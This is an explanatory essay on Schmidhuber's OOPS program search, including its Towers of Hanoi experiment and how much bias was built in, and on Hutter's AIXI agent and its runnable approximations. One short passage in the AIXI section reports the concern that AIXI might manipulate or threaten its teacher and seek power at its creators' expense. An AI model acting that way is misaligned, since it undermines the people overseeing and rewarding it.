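Building programs this way also avoids wasted tests. If the first three instructions cause an error, OOPS discards every longer program that starts with them, without having to write any of them out. And length need not make a program improbable. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its instructions, each of which may depend on what has happened so far:

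$$P(q) = \prod_i P_i(q_i \mid s_i)$$

Here *q_i* is the instruction at position *i*, and *s_i* is the state of the computer when OOPS chooses it. In many programming languages an opening bracket must follow the word "while", so that bracket has probability 1 and makes the program longer without making it harder to find.

### What frozen code saves

A later program can call a frozen program as a subroutine, or copy it into working memory, edit the copy and run the result. Suppose a 30-bit routine solves the first task, and the second task needs that routine plus 30 bits of new code. If each program runs for a thousand steps on a computer that executes a billion steps a second, searching for all 60 bits at once takes about 36,500 years, before any constant factors. With OOPS, the search for the first routine takes 18 minutes. If a call to the frozen routine takes eight bits, the second task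 needs a 38-bit program, which takes about three days to find.

OOPS differs from adaptive Levin search mainly in that freezing a program does not make any other program less probable. While only two programs are stored, a program that begins by calling the third stops with an error. Once a third is stored, the same opening works, and the probability it always had is no longer wasted. The drawback is that the designer has to include instructions for calling, copying and editing stored code from the beginning, so they take up some of the probability even on the first task, when there is no stored code to use.

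### How an opening can change the search

OOPS keeps the probability of each possible next instruction in ordinary working memory, where a running program can change it, so the first few instructions of a program can alter the search for the rest. One instruction in Schmidhuber's language, *boostq*, raises the probability of every instruction that appears in a chosen frozen program. Other instructions adjust a single probability, or save a whole set of probabilities and switch to it later.

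Suppose the language has 64 equally likely instructions and a frozen program contains five different ones. Boosting that program raises the probability of each of the five from 1.6% to about 17%. If the next solution uses seven instructions, all from those five, its probability without the boost is 64^-7, or about 2 in 10 trillion. The boost needs two more instructions, one to name the frozen program and one to apply *boostq*, which together have a probability of 1 in 4,096. Even so, the nine-instruction version is about 4,300 times more probable than the seven-instruction one. The two extra instructions lower the probability by the same factor however long the rest of the solution is, so boosting helps more with longer solutions.

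If the solution needs other instructions, the boost makes them harder to find, but only in programs that begin with the boost. Other programs keep their old probabilities. In adaptive Levin search, a bad change affects the whole next search, whereas in OOPS it wastes only the time given to its own branch.

OOPS combines learning with metalearning by using the same rule to divide time among programs that try to solve the task directly and programs that first try to improve the search for a solution. In Schmidhuber's main experiment, opening instructions that made the code of an earlier solution more likely to be used helped OOPS find a program for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

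He describes this as rewriting the search procedure. An opening can change the probabilities of what follows it, but not the equal division of time, the doubling of the limit or the rule that OOPS freezes the first program to succeed. The new probabilities also disappear when the search moves to another branch, so a later program has to recreate them, perhaps by starting with the frozen program that contains the opening.

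### Undoing each program's effects

Levin search assumes unlimited memory, so each program can have its own. On a real computer, billions of candidates have to share the same memory, and each may leave it altered. Schmidhuber's procedure *Try* treats the possible programs as a tree in which every instruction is a branch. It follows one branch as far as it can, then steps back and takes the next:

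1. Run the program built so far. Before changing a memory cell for the first time, record its old contents.
2. Stop running it if it causes an error, solves the tasks, exceeds its time limit or needs another instruction. The time limit is the program's probability times *T*.
3. If it needs another instruction, try each possible one in turn by applying the whole procedure to the longer program.
4. When no possibilities remain, restore the recorded cells and go back one instruction.

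Try restores only the cells that a program has changed, so undoing a run takes at most about as long as the run itself. It also saves time by running a shared opening only once for all the programs that begin with it. When a new program has to solve several tasks, Try executes one instruction on each task in turn and stops as soon as the program fails on any of them.

The designer has to make sure that OOPS can interrupt and undo every instruction, because a single instruction may be a large piece of software, such as a theorem prover or a simulated robot's arm movement. Schmidhuber also had to write his own interpreter, since existing ones hide part of their memory management and Try needs control over all of it.

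### How strong is the guarantee?

Suppose a program *p* with probability P(p) solves the current set of tasks in *k* steps. Schmidhuber calculates that OOPS finds a solution within 8*k*/P(p) steps, which makes it 8-bias-optimal. The 8 is the product of three factors of 2, which come from dividing the time between two searches, doubling the time limit, and undoing changes. If one counts the doubling as strictly as in the earlier bound for Levin search, it can contribute a factor of 4, for a total of 16. Neither figure includes hardware overhead, such as measuring time and switching between tasks. With that included, he expects a slowdown by a factor of less than about 100 on ordinary computers. This is small compared with factors like 2^40, and in return nobody has to know in advance whether the old solutions will help.

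OOPS also keeps searching after it has found a perfect program, because it cannot tell that the program is perfect. Schmidhuber wrote in 2002 that this would waste at most half of all future time. The 2004 version of the paper raises that limit to three quarters.

He concludes that no bias-optimal searcher with the same initial bias and the same stored code will solve the current tasks substantially faster. This is true of the guarantees, but not of every individual search. A learner could spend half its time on OOPS and half on a method that learns from near misses. Its *n* would only double, and it could solve some tasks far sooner. OOPS learns nothing from near misses, because its tests return only yes or no and Try erases whatever an unsuccessful program has computed.

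OOPS freezes the first program that succeeds, which may not be the most useful one to have later. In the 1997 maze, the simplest program for goal 5 was a worse starting point for goal 6 than a slightly more complex one. OOPS could likewise store the simpler program. Its search for fresh programs limits the harm from a poor choice, but the optimality guarantee doesn't mean that OOPS stored the best possible code. Schmidhuber calls bias-optimality "a particular restricted notion of optimality". It suits tasks with quick tests better than tasks where judging a single behaviour could take a robot's whole lifetime.

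### The teacher's share

OOPS does not invent easier tasks for itself. Given one hard problem, it might test programs that break the problem into parts, but it has no reason to freeze a partial solution before it has solved the whole. The speed-up comes from information that someone else put into the order of the tasks, and Schmidhuber says that this is why "ordered" is in the name. (He later proposed PowerPlay, a system that looks for its own tasks.)

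A bad task order can waste more time than it saves. In the example with the 30-bit routine, the 18 minutes spent on the first task were well spent. If the first task had instead required an unrelated 45-bit program, solving it would have taken more than a year and contributed nothing to the second. The guarantee covers each task given what OOPS has already stored, so it does not prevent a teacher from wasting time by setting the wrong tasks.

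Even a sensible teacher can't assume that old solutions will help. Two programs picked at random almost never have anything useful in common, though Schmidhuber argues that people don't pick tasks at random and that teachers in particular tend to set problems with similar solutions. That seems fair, but Schmidhuber and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that two solutions may share a great deal of information and still be so hard to derive from each other that the learner saves no time.

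### Robots, changing rewards and a growing memory

OOPS needs an environment that it can reset. It can plan a robot arm's movements in a simulation, where Try can undo a failed attempt. If a physical arm knocks over a glass, Try cannot undo that. In 2002 Schmidhuber wrote that without resets OOPS "loses its theoretical foundation" and becomes a heuristic. In 2004 he wrote that it loses parts of that foundation.

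OOPS also does not try to predict what the next task will be. Schmidhuber illustrates this with an agent that may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial *n* the left box contains 100*n* Swiss francs and the right box 2^*n*. The left box holds more for the first nine trials, with 900 francs against 512 in the ninth, but in the tenth the right box holds 1,024 against 1,000. A search for the policy that would have worked best so far still chooses the left box in the tenth trial, whereas a learner that had worked out the pattern would switch. Schmidhuber sketches an extension with two copies of OOPS, one searching for a program that predicts the environment and the other using those predictions to search for good actions, but he does not claim that this is the best use of limited time.

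As OOPS solves more tasks, its growing memory becomes a problem. It never deletes a frozen program, and it adds each new one to the end of a single list. OOPS automatically gives half of the search time to the most recent solution, but a program that uses any other has to compute its address or number. If there are a thousand frozen programs and all are equally easy to name, choosing one takes about ten bits, which makes the search about a thousand times longer. In practice, the oldest programs tend to be the easiest to reach, whether or not they are the most useful, because their numbers are smaller and small numbers generally take fewer instructions to compute.

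Schmidhuber expects OOPS to deal with this by learning. He suggests that much of what later programs contain will be knowledge about how to find, edit and use earlier ones. The language can express a program that works as an index, so one could appear. But OOPS would freeze an index only as part of a program that solved the current task, so the teacher might have to set tasks that reward good record-keeping.

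## What did OOPS learn in its experiment, and how much was built in?

In 2002 Schmidhuber gave OOPS two sets of thirty tasks. Task *n* of the first set was to find a program that could write *k* ones followed by *k* twos for any *k* up to *n*. Task *n* of the second set was to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with any number of disks up to *n*. The run took about four days on a 1.5 GHz personal computer, at one to two million time steps a second. The software was about a dozen pages of C, mostly comments and documentation.

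The Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a pile of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the pile to the third peg one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is seven for three disks and more than a billion for thirty, so searching through sequences of moves soon becomes hopeless. But a very short program can generate all the moves. To shift *n* disks, it shifts the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then shifts the *n* − 1 disks onto it. Such a program is recursive, which means that it calls itself on a smaller case.

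### Seventy-three instructions

Schmidhuber wrote a programming language for the experiment, modelled on an older language, FORTH. Its programs work on a stack, a pile of numbers where most instructions take their inputs from the top and leave their results there. There were 61 basic instructions, for arithmetic, comparisons, copying, jumps, function calls and changing probabilities. Another seven were small programs he had assembled from the basic ones. The last five were specific to the tasks. One wrote a 1, one wrote a 2, one moved a disk, and two each swapped the roles of two pegs.

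Every instruction has a number, and a program can put these numbers on the stack and then run them as code. The two most important programs that OOPS found both build a procedure this way and then run it.

### Four days of search

| Time steps so far | Clock time | Newly solved | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480,000 | under 1 second | 1 one, 1 two | 2 instructions |
| 10 million | 10 seconds | 2 of each | extended to 6 |
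| 100 million | 1 minute | 3 of each | extended to 11 |
| 2.85 billion | under 1 hour | 4 of each | extended to 19 |
| 3 billion | a few minutes later | 5 of each | extended to 26 |
| 30.7 billion | 0.3 days | 6 to 30 of each | new, 5 instructions |
| 30.7 billion | under 1 millisecond later | Hanoi, 1 disk | 1 instruction |
| 260 billion | more than 1 day | 2 disks | new, 8 instructions |
| 541 billion | about 3 days | 3 disks | new, 10 instructions |
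| 679 billion | about 4 days | 4 to 30 disks | unchanged |

The first successful program, *defnp 2toD*, looks like a fluke. The instruction *defnp* starts the definition of a procedure and, as a side effect, records the number of inputs on the stack where the answer belongs. This task has one input, so *defnp* put a 1 in the right place, and *2toD* only had to write a 2 after it. OOPS then extended this program four times, until it had 26 instructions and handled five of each digit.

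On the sixth task, the search for fresh programs found a solution first: *defnp c1 calltp c2 endnp*, which writes a 1, calls itself with *n* reduced by one, and then writes a 2. For *n* = 3 this gives three ones and, as the calls finish, three twos. The program works for any *n*, so the other 24 tasks in the set took about 20 milliseconds. Schmidhuber notes that the search for this program did not benefit at all from the five tasks that OOPS had already solved.

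OOPS spent three quarters of the whole run finding programs for two and three disks. The three-disk program turned out to be a general Hanoi solver. The remaining 27 tasks still took about 25% of the run because the solver takes so long to execute. It ran for 33 billion steps on thirty disks alone.

In all, OOPS tested 94 billion program beginnings and executed 345 billion instructions. That is fewer than four instructions per beginning, because most beginnings quickly caused an error or used up their time.

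Schmidhuber calls the method quick in a practical sense, since the total for all sixty tasks was only about 20 times what the finished solver needs for thirty disks. This ratio depends on where the tasks stop, and it reflects the length of Hanoi solutions more than the speed of the search. Each additional disk doubles the solver's running time, so it needs only about 32 million steps for twenty disks. OOPS used 541 billion steps before it found the solver, about 17,000 times as many.

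### The Hanoi solver, instruction by instruction

At the start of each Hanoi task the stack holds the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which stand for the source, spare and target pegs, and the number of disks. OOPS found this program:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| *c3* | Puts the number 3 on the stack |
| *dec* | Subtracts 1, which leaves 2 |
| *boostq* | Raises the probability of every instruction in frozen program number 2, the five-instruction solver for ones and twos |
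| *defnp* | Begins a procedure that stops if there are no disks left and otherwise reduces the number of disks by one |
| *c4* | Adds instruction 4 to the procedure: swap the spare and target pegs for the next call |
| *calltp* | Adds a call of the procedure to itself |
| *c3* | Adds instruction 3: move a disk from source to target |
| *c5* | Adds instruction 5: swap the source and spare pegs for the next call |
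| *calltp* | Adds a second call of the procedure to itself |
| *endnp* | Completes the procedure and runs it |

(The paper numbers the peg instructions inconsistently. The table follows the list in its appendix, which fits the solver.)

The last seven instructions are the textbook solution, apart from one unnecessary copy of the inputs. The first three move no disks and only change the search for the other seven. Three of the five instructions they boost, *defnp*, *calltp* and *endnp*, make a procedure recursive, and the Hanoi solver needs all three. It doesn't call the earlier solver, which would be useless for moving disks.

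The program computes 2 as 3 − 1 even though the language has an instruction, *c2*, that supplies 2 directly. It does so because Schmidhuber had raised the probabilities of *c3* and *dec* by hand before the Hanoi tasks, but not that of *c2*. This made the two-step version about eleven times more probable than the direct one.

### What the easier tasks saved

Each of the language's 73 instructions started with a weight of 1, and an instruction's probability is its weight divided by the total. Boosting an instruction adds 73 to its weight. For the Hanoi tasks, Schmidhuber boosted six instructions by hand: *c3*, *c4*, *c5*, *dec*, *by2* (which doubles a number) and *boostq* itself. This raised the total weight from 73 to 511. Each boosted instruction then had a probability of 74/511, or 14.5%, and each of the others 1/511, or 0.2%.

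The program's opening consists of three boosted instructions, so its probability is (74/511)³, or 0.3%. It boosts five more, which brings the total to 12 × 73 = 876. All seven of the remaining instructions are now among the boosted ones, with a probability of 74/876, or 8.4%, each. The whole program therefore has the probability

$$\left(\frac{74}{511}\right)^3\left(\frac{74}{876}\right)^7 \approx 9.3\times 10^{-11}$$

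Without the earlier solution to draw on, OOPS would have had to find the last seven instructions directly. Three of them had boosts and four did not, which gives

$$\left(\frac{74}{511}\right)^3\left(\frac{1}{511}\right)^4 \approx 4.5\times 10^{-14}$$

The first figure is about 33 bits and the second about 44, so the easier tasks saved about 11 bits of search, a factor of roughly 2,100. Schmidhuber rounds this to "a factor of 1000 or so". Comparing the solver's probability with the 9 × 10^-14 it would have in a language without any boosts also gives a factor of about 1000. He estimates that without the easier tasks the search would have taken several years instead of a few days.

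The 11 bits are a net gain. The opening makes each of the four recursion instructions (*calltp* occurs twice) about 43 times more probable, which gains nearly 22 bits. But finding the opening takes more than 8 bits, and *c3*, *c4* and *c5* together lose a little over 2, because their boosts are now a smaller share of the total.

The saving also depended on the boosts that Schmidhuber had set by hand. If all 73 instructions had started with equal probabilities, OOPS could have used the shorter opening *c2 boostq*. But *c3*, *c4* and *c5* would have had no boosts, and would have become six times less probable once the opening boosted five other instructions. A program with this opening would have been about 50 times less probable than the plain seven-instruction solver, so looking up the earlier solution would have wasted time. The hand-set boosts helped only in combination with the earlier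 solution. By themselves, they halved the plain solver's probability.

### What the designer put in

Schmidhuber is open about this and lists several "more or less hidden sources of initial bias". Some of them concern the puzzle itself:

- Each peg has a symbol, and the program knows the number of disks in advance. Schmidhuber calls this "substantial, nontrivial prior knowledge".
- The two swapping instructions make exactly the changes that the two recursive calls require. Without them, OOPS would have had to discover how to rearrange the pegs from general stack operations.
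- The task-specific instructions have the lowest numbers, so a program can refer to any of them with a single instruction such as *c4*.
- Schmidhuber set boosts for the first set of tasks, then withdrew some of them and set new ones for the second. OOPS did not have to notice that the kind of task had changed.

The recursion instructions, *defnp*, *calltp* and *endnp*, are a larger contribution, though the paper's discussion of bias hardly mentions them. They are three of the seven small programs that Schmidhuber wrote in advance, and he describes them as useful for defining procedures that "call themselves on decreasing problem sizes", which is the central idea of the Hanoi solution. Their definitions contain 13, 6 and 11 basic instructions, not counting the final return. If they are written out in full, the last seven instructions of the solver become 39. With 73 equally likely choices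 for each instruction, that takes about 240 bits instead of 43. There may well be a shorter way to write the same recursion in basic instructions, but even a version half as long would need about 120 bits, which is more than any computer could search.

OOPS might have found such templates itself, given a long enough series of tasks that led up to them. The experiment didn't test this, because it started with the templates in place. OOPS only had to learn that these three instructions were worth trying.

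The training sequence was a deliberate choice as well. Schmidhuber first ran OOPS on the Hanoi tasks alone, with 71 instructions, leaving out the two that write digits because these tasks didn't need them. In a week it solved no more than three disks. He concluded that the initial bias towards these tasks was still too weak, and added the ones and twos "to teach it something about recursion". He chose this easier kind of task because he knew that both kinds had recursive solutions, though he calls them "seemingly unrelated".

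Another of his calculations shows how much the choice of instructions matters. With hindsight, one could remove every instruction that the last part of the solver doesn't use. Schmidhuber counts seven remaining instructions (really six, because one occurs twice) and gets a probability of 1/7^7 for that part, or about 1.2 × 10^-6 (20 bits). OOPS would then solve the ten-disk puzzle within an hour, without first learning from easier tasks. Compared with 73 equally likely instructions, the smaller set would save about 24 bits, more than twice what OOPS saved by learning.

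### Proof of principle, or mostly built in?

*Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* (Schmidhuber, 2002), a short conference version of the work, presents OOPS as the first general system to learn a universal solver for the puzzle. Among earlier learning systems, a reinforcement learner from 1986 managed three disks and a rule-learning system from 1985 managed five. Planning programs, which search systematically through moves instead of learning, tended to fail above fifteen disks on the computers of the time. OOPS handled thirty, although its language included many instructions that it didn't need.

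The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the planners were looking for a list of moves and nobody had given them templates for recursion. Still, the 73 instructions included no Hanoi solver, and OOPS was not programmed to look up its second frozen program before attempting the third Hanoi task. OOPS discovered by search that using three instructions to change the search was worthwhile. This is metalearning in the sense used here, and it happened on an ordinary PC under a rule with a proven time limit. The experiment succeeded as a test of whether the mechanism works at all, and Schmidhuber claims little more for it. He writes that the aim was to illustrate how OOPS works, not to find the most reasonable bias for particular problems.

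The experiment is weak evidence that a machine can learn to learn from nothing. Across sixty tasks, an old solution helped OOPS find a substantially different new one only once, and that saved 11 bits under boosts that a person had set. In every other case of reuse, the old program already solved the next task, or nearly did. By the same arithmetic as before, the solver for ones and twos had a probability of about 3.4 × 10^-10, or 31 bits, so the two main discoveries, at 31 and 33 bits, were similarly difficult. A learner that was building on its own progress should be able to make larger and larger discoveries, measured in the original language, for the same effort. Two discoveries are too few to show such a trend. Showing it would have required a third and a fourth kind of task, with solutions well out of reach of the original search, but the experiment ended with the second kind, at thirty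 disks.

### Later uses

Very few people seem to have used OOPS since. *General methods for Search and reinforcement Learning*, a project page from USI, the university in Lugano, covers the year from April 2002 and mentions work in progress on games and robotics. The robotics work led to a conference paper, *Bias-Optimal Incremental Learning of Control Sequences for Virtual Robots* (Schmidhuber, Zhumatiy and Gagliolo, 2004), which applied OOPS to planning movements in a realistic physics simulation. One difficulty there is that instructions differ enormously in how long they take to run. Composing a program takes very little time, while an instruction such as "stretch the arm until it touches something" may take a great deal. The work on games does not seem to have led to a published result.

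The systems most similar to OOPS come from a separate attempt to build Solomonoff's incremental learner. Eray Özkural's *Gigamachine* searches through programs in Scheme, a general-purpose language, and uses a grammar with adjustable probabilities so that it never generates a program with a syntax error. After each success, it updates the grammar by raising the probabilities of the rules that the solution used, storing the solution for reuse, and learning both common programming idioms and fragments that recur in several solutions. This is closer to adaptive Levin search than to OOPS, because the designer fixed the update method.

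*Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning* (2011) describes a parallel version of this system and tests its updates on one short and one long training sequence. The only timing comes from *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011). The system solved six simple problems in 245 seconds on hardware that performed half a trillion operations a second, which is up to 120 trillion operations in total. Each problem was to work out a function from examples of its inputs and outputs (deterministic operator induction). The paper concludes from these results and the speed-up in OOPS that incremental learning should be an additional axiom of AI. It argues that a system without a memory for programs cannot solve many induction problems at all, whatever search it uses. That may be true, but two sets of toy problems are weak evidence for an axiom.

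cybertronai's *Schmidhuber Problems* (2026), a public collection of 58 experiments rewritten to run on a laptop, lists the Hanoi result as reproduced, but the replication is partial. The version in cybertronai's *oops-towers-of-hanoi* is much simpler than the original, with only four instructions: move a disk, swap the target and spare pegs, swap the source and spare pegs, and call the most recently stored program. The search went through 2,461 candidates at two disks and 3,232 at three, where it found a six-instruction solver that works for every larger number of disks. Solving the puzzle for every size up to ten disks took about 20 milliseconds in total.

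This version confirms that storing and calling earlier solutions can shorten a search. cybertronai estimates that without a stored two-disk program, the three-disk solution would need about 21 instructions, and there are more than four trillion programs of that length, but nobody ran this comparison. This version doesn't test the more interesting claim, that OOPS can learn to change its own search, because its programs cannot alter any probabilities. It also saves the arrangement of the pegs before every call and restores it afterwards, and cybertronai notes that without this help the search finds a different program for each number of disks. With two bits per instruction, the solver is 12 bits long, compared with 33 for the one OOPS found after training on ones and twos.

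## What is Hutter's universal agent, and can any version of it run?

OOPS needs a quick test for each task and an environment it can reset after a failed attempt. A robot in a kitchen has neither, because its actions have lasting effects and it learns how well it is doing only from occasional rewards. Hutter's AIXI defines the best possible agent for this harder situation, assuming unlimited computing power.

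Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would not make AI trivial. It would solve chess, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those problems exactly. He offers AIXI as such a definition.

### The formula

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle *k* the agent chooses an action *a_k*, and the environment returns an observation *o_k*, such as a camera image, and a reward *r_k*, which is a number. Rewards can be rare. In chess the agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. If the agent lives for *m* cycles, AIXI's action in cycle *k* is

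$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *x_i* stands for the observation and reward of cycle *i* together, and the subscript 1:*m* means all the cycles from 1 to *m*. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- Each *q* is a program for a universal computer *U* and represents one way the environment might work. Given the agent's actions, it prints observations and rewards. The last sum covers every program that reproduces the history so far and then prints the particular future under consideration. A program of ℓ(*q*) bits has the weight 2^-ℓ(*q*), as in Solomonoff's theory of prediction.
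- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- The alternating sums and maxima do the planning. The agent can't choose what it will observe, so it averages over the possibilities. It can choose its own later actions, so it assumes that it will take the best one each time, given what it has seen by then.
- The first "arg max" picks the action with the highest value.

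AIXI needs no separate learning rule, because any program whose output contradicts the history drops out of the sum and the remaining programs count for more. Environments that involve chance need no special treatment, because a mixture of deterministic programs can represent them.

### Two buttons

Suppose a box has two buttons, and only two programs still fit the history. In both, button A pays 1 franc per press. In the first program, 8 bits long, button B pays nothing. In the second, 11 bits long, button B pays 5 francs per press. The weights 2^-8 and 2^-11 have a ratio of 8 to 1, so AIXI gives the first program a probability of 8/9 and the second 1/9.

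With one press left, A is worth 1 franc and B only 5/9 of a franc, so AIXI presses A. With three presses left, pressing A every time earns 3 francs. If AIXI presses B first and the second program is right, it keeps pressing B and earns 15 francs. If the first program is right, it goes back to A and earns 2 francs. The weighted average is about 3.44 francs, so AIXI presses B. If B pays nothing, AIXI rules out the second program and never presses B again.

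Designers of learning systems usually add a rule that makes the system try new things occasionally. AIXI doesn't need one, because its planning over the mixture already accounts for what it could learn from an experiment.

### What Hutter has proved about AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) adapts a proof of Hutter's to give the firmest result about AIXI, a limit on its prediction error. Error here is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. AIXI's total expected error over any number of steps is at most *K* × ln 2, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment. If *K* is 100, the total is at most about 69, so the errors must eventually shrink toward zero.

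This bound covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes. An agent that never looked more than one press ahead would press A forever. Its predictions about A would be perfect, but it would never find out whether B pays 5 francs.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a weak guarantee which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that you would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system would drive far better because it starts with knowledge about roads, and Pareto optimality allows this as long as the system does worse than AIXI in some other environment.

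A stronger property is self-optimisation, where the agent's average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter proved this for a variant of AIXI, but no agent can achieve it in every environment. For example, if one of two doors leads to a room with no exit and no further rewards, an agent that does not know which door this is may choose it and be unable to recover.

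AIXI also earns the highest average reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, because its formula maximises that average. The average reveals little about how well AIXI does in any one environment. It also depends on the choice of universal computer, and some choices are bad. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI from rewards to other goals, acknowledges that objective optimality is difficult to prove for agents meant to succeed almost anywhere.

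In 2012 Hutter argued that AIXI has most or all of the properties of an intelligent agent, but added that most of these claims had yet to be addressed. He hoped someone would show that AIXI learns to reason logically when doing so brings rewards. Even for an AIXI that earns its rewards by predicting correctly, he knew of "only weak and limited rigorous results".

AIXI's measure of success is a reward from outside, and the agent may be able to influence whoever provides it. Hutter's list of open social questions includes the possibility that AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* says that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever form of reward they chose. A Levin search can't influence its test in this way, because a fixed procedure checks its answers.

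### Why more computing time may not lead to AIXI's answer

A quantity is limit-computable if some program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. Such a program is useful because it can be stopped at any time to get its latest answer. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit-computable to guide practical research, and they show that AIXI is not.

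One reason is that two actions may have equal value. In the example with the buttons, A and B are worth exactly 2 francs each when two presses are left. That is easy to see with two programs, but AIXI's values come from infinite sums that a computer can only approximate. The estimate for A may be slightly higher at one moment and the estimate for B at the next, so the computer may keep switching between them forever.

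The other reason applies to agents with an infinite future. Some programs in AIXI's mixture eventually stop printing, as if the world had ended. Hutter's original definition of value assumes that the agent survives forever, and no general test can identify the programs that will keep printing.

Each problem has a solution. An ε-optimal agent accepts any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. A program for such an agent could keep its current choice until another looks better by more than ε/2. It would eventually stop switching as its estimates converge. Leike and Hutter also replace the definition of value with one that adds up rewards cycle by cycle, including in worlds that end. With both changes, the agent becomes limit-computable but still not computable.

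In 2012 Hutter called AIXI limit-computable, but he was describing an agent with a fixed lifetime. The later proof that AIXI is not limit-computable assumes an infinite future and the original definition of value, so the two claims don't conflict. For a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable but leave open whether it is limit-computable.

### AIXItl and the cost of each action

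Hutter's AIXItl could in principle run on an ordinary computer. It considers only agent programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program produces an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Choosing the highest estimate would favour programs that overestimate, so AIXItl first searches through formal proofs and admits only programs that provably never overestimate their reward. In each cycle it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Hutter describes AIXItl as effectively more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits of time and length.

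Each cycle takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps. If *l* is 40 and *t* is a million, AIXItl needs as many steps for every action as the 35-year Levin search for a 40-bit program needs in total. A game of noughts and crosses in which it makes five moves would last about 175 years. With *l* reduced to 20, an action would take 17 minutes, but 20 bits is less than three characters of text. AIXItl also needs an initial search through proofs, which takes time exponential in their length.

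Faster computers would help little. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, including Hutter, estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, counting better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms. Ten years of such growth would multiply it by ten billion. If AIXItl could use all of that, *l* could rise by 33 bits, or about four characters. The report also concludes that brute-force approximations of AIXI in general would need very rapidly growing resources for linear improvements in intelligence, which makes them more interesting in theory than in practice.

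Direct computation works in very small environments. Hutter mentions a brute-force approximation for repeated games in which two players have two moves each. Any larger environment requires giving up part of the agent's definition.

### Context trees in place of programs

Veness, Hutter and colleagues built the best-known runnable version, MC-AIXI-CTW. They replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees, and exhaustive planning with random sampling.

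A context tree predicts the next bit of the agent's history from the most recent bits. One tree might use one probability after a 1, another after 10 and a third after 00. Each of these cases is a leaf of the tree and keeps its own count of what came next. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the leaf predicts a 1 with probability

$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

so three ones and one zero give 3.5/5, or 70%. The prior again favours simplicity. Writing down the shape of this three-leaf tree takes five bits if the maximum depth is three, so its weight is 2^-5.

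Suppose the history is 101010101 and the agent considers only two trees, one that uses no earlier bits as context and one that uses the last bit. They start with equal weight. The eight bits after the initial 1 contain four zeros and four ones, so the first tree gives them a probability of about 0.1%. The second tree gives them about 7.5%, because a 0 always follows a 1 and a 1 always follows a 0. That is 70 times as much, so the second tree now has 70/71 of the weight. It gives a 90% probability that the next bit is 0, and the mixture of the two trees gives about 89%.

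The number of trees grows extremely fast with their depth. There are five of depth two or less, 26 of depth three or less and 458,330 of depth five or less. Context-tree weighting, a method from data compression, calculates the exact mixture without listing them. All the trees share their parts, so a single full tree can hold the counts for every one of them. Each node of the full tree combines two possibilities with equal weight, stopping there or looking one bit further back:

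$$P_w^{n} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{kt}^{n} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

*P_kt* is the probability of the data calculated from the node's own counts, and the last two factors come from its branches. In a tree of depth five, a new bit changes only the six nodes on one path. The agent keeps a separate full tree for each bit of an observation and reward.

### Simulations in place of exhaustive planning

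The largest test was a version of the arcade game Pacman with four actions and 24 bits of observation and reward per cycle. Planning just four cycles ahead with AIXI's formula would mean considering up to 2^104 (about 2 × 10^31) combinations of actions, observations and rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW instead simulated 500 futures before each move during training, using its context trees to generate the observations and rewards.

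It stores the results in a search tree. Each simulation follows promising actions through the part of the tree that already exists, adds one new position, and continues with random actions until it reaches the planning limit. It then updates the average reward of every position on the way. To choose an action *a* in a position *h*, it takes the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

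The first term is the average reward after that action, scaled by the planning distance *m* and the range of possible rewards, from α to β. In the second term, *T* counts earlier visits, and the constant *C* sets how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried. Suppose *C* is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. One action averages 0.6 over 80 tries and another averages 0.5 over 20. Their totals are 0.84 and 0.98, so the next simulation tries the second action even though its average is lower.

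With unlimited simulations, the estimates would converge on those of exhaustive planning over the same number of cycles. But the agent plans only a few cycles ahead, so it misses experiments whose rewards come only later, like the one-press agent that never tries B. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent act at random some of the time during training, which AIXI doesn't need to do.

### Nine small games

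They tested the agent on nine games. The table converts their settings into cycles. "Memory" is how far back the context trees could reach, and the last column is how long the training rule kept at least half of the actions random.

| Game | Memory | Planning distance | Mostly random until cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four squares | 11 | 10 | 58 |
| Cheese maze | 9 | 8 | 6,900 |
| Tiger | 9 | 5 | 6,800 |
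| Extended Tiger | 7 | 4 | 68,000 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 24 | 12 | 5,900 |
| Noughts and crosses | 2.6 | 9 | 693,000 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 5 | 4 | 69,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 5 | 2 | 6,800 |
| Pacman | 3.7 | 4 | 69,000 |

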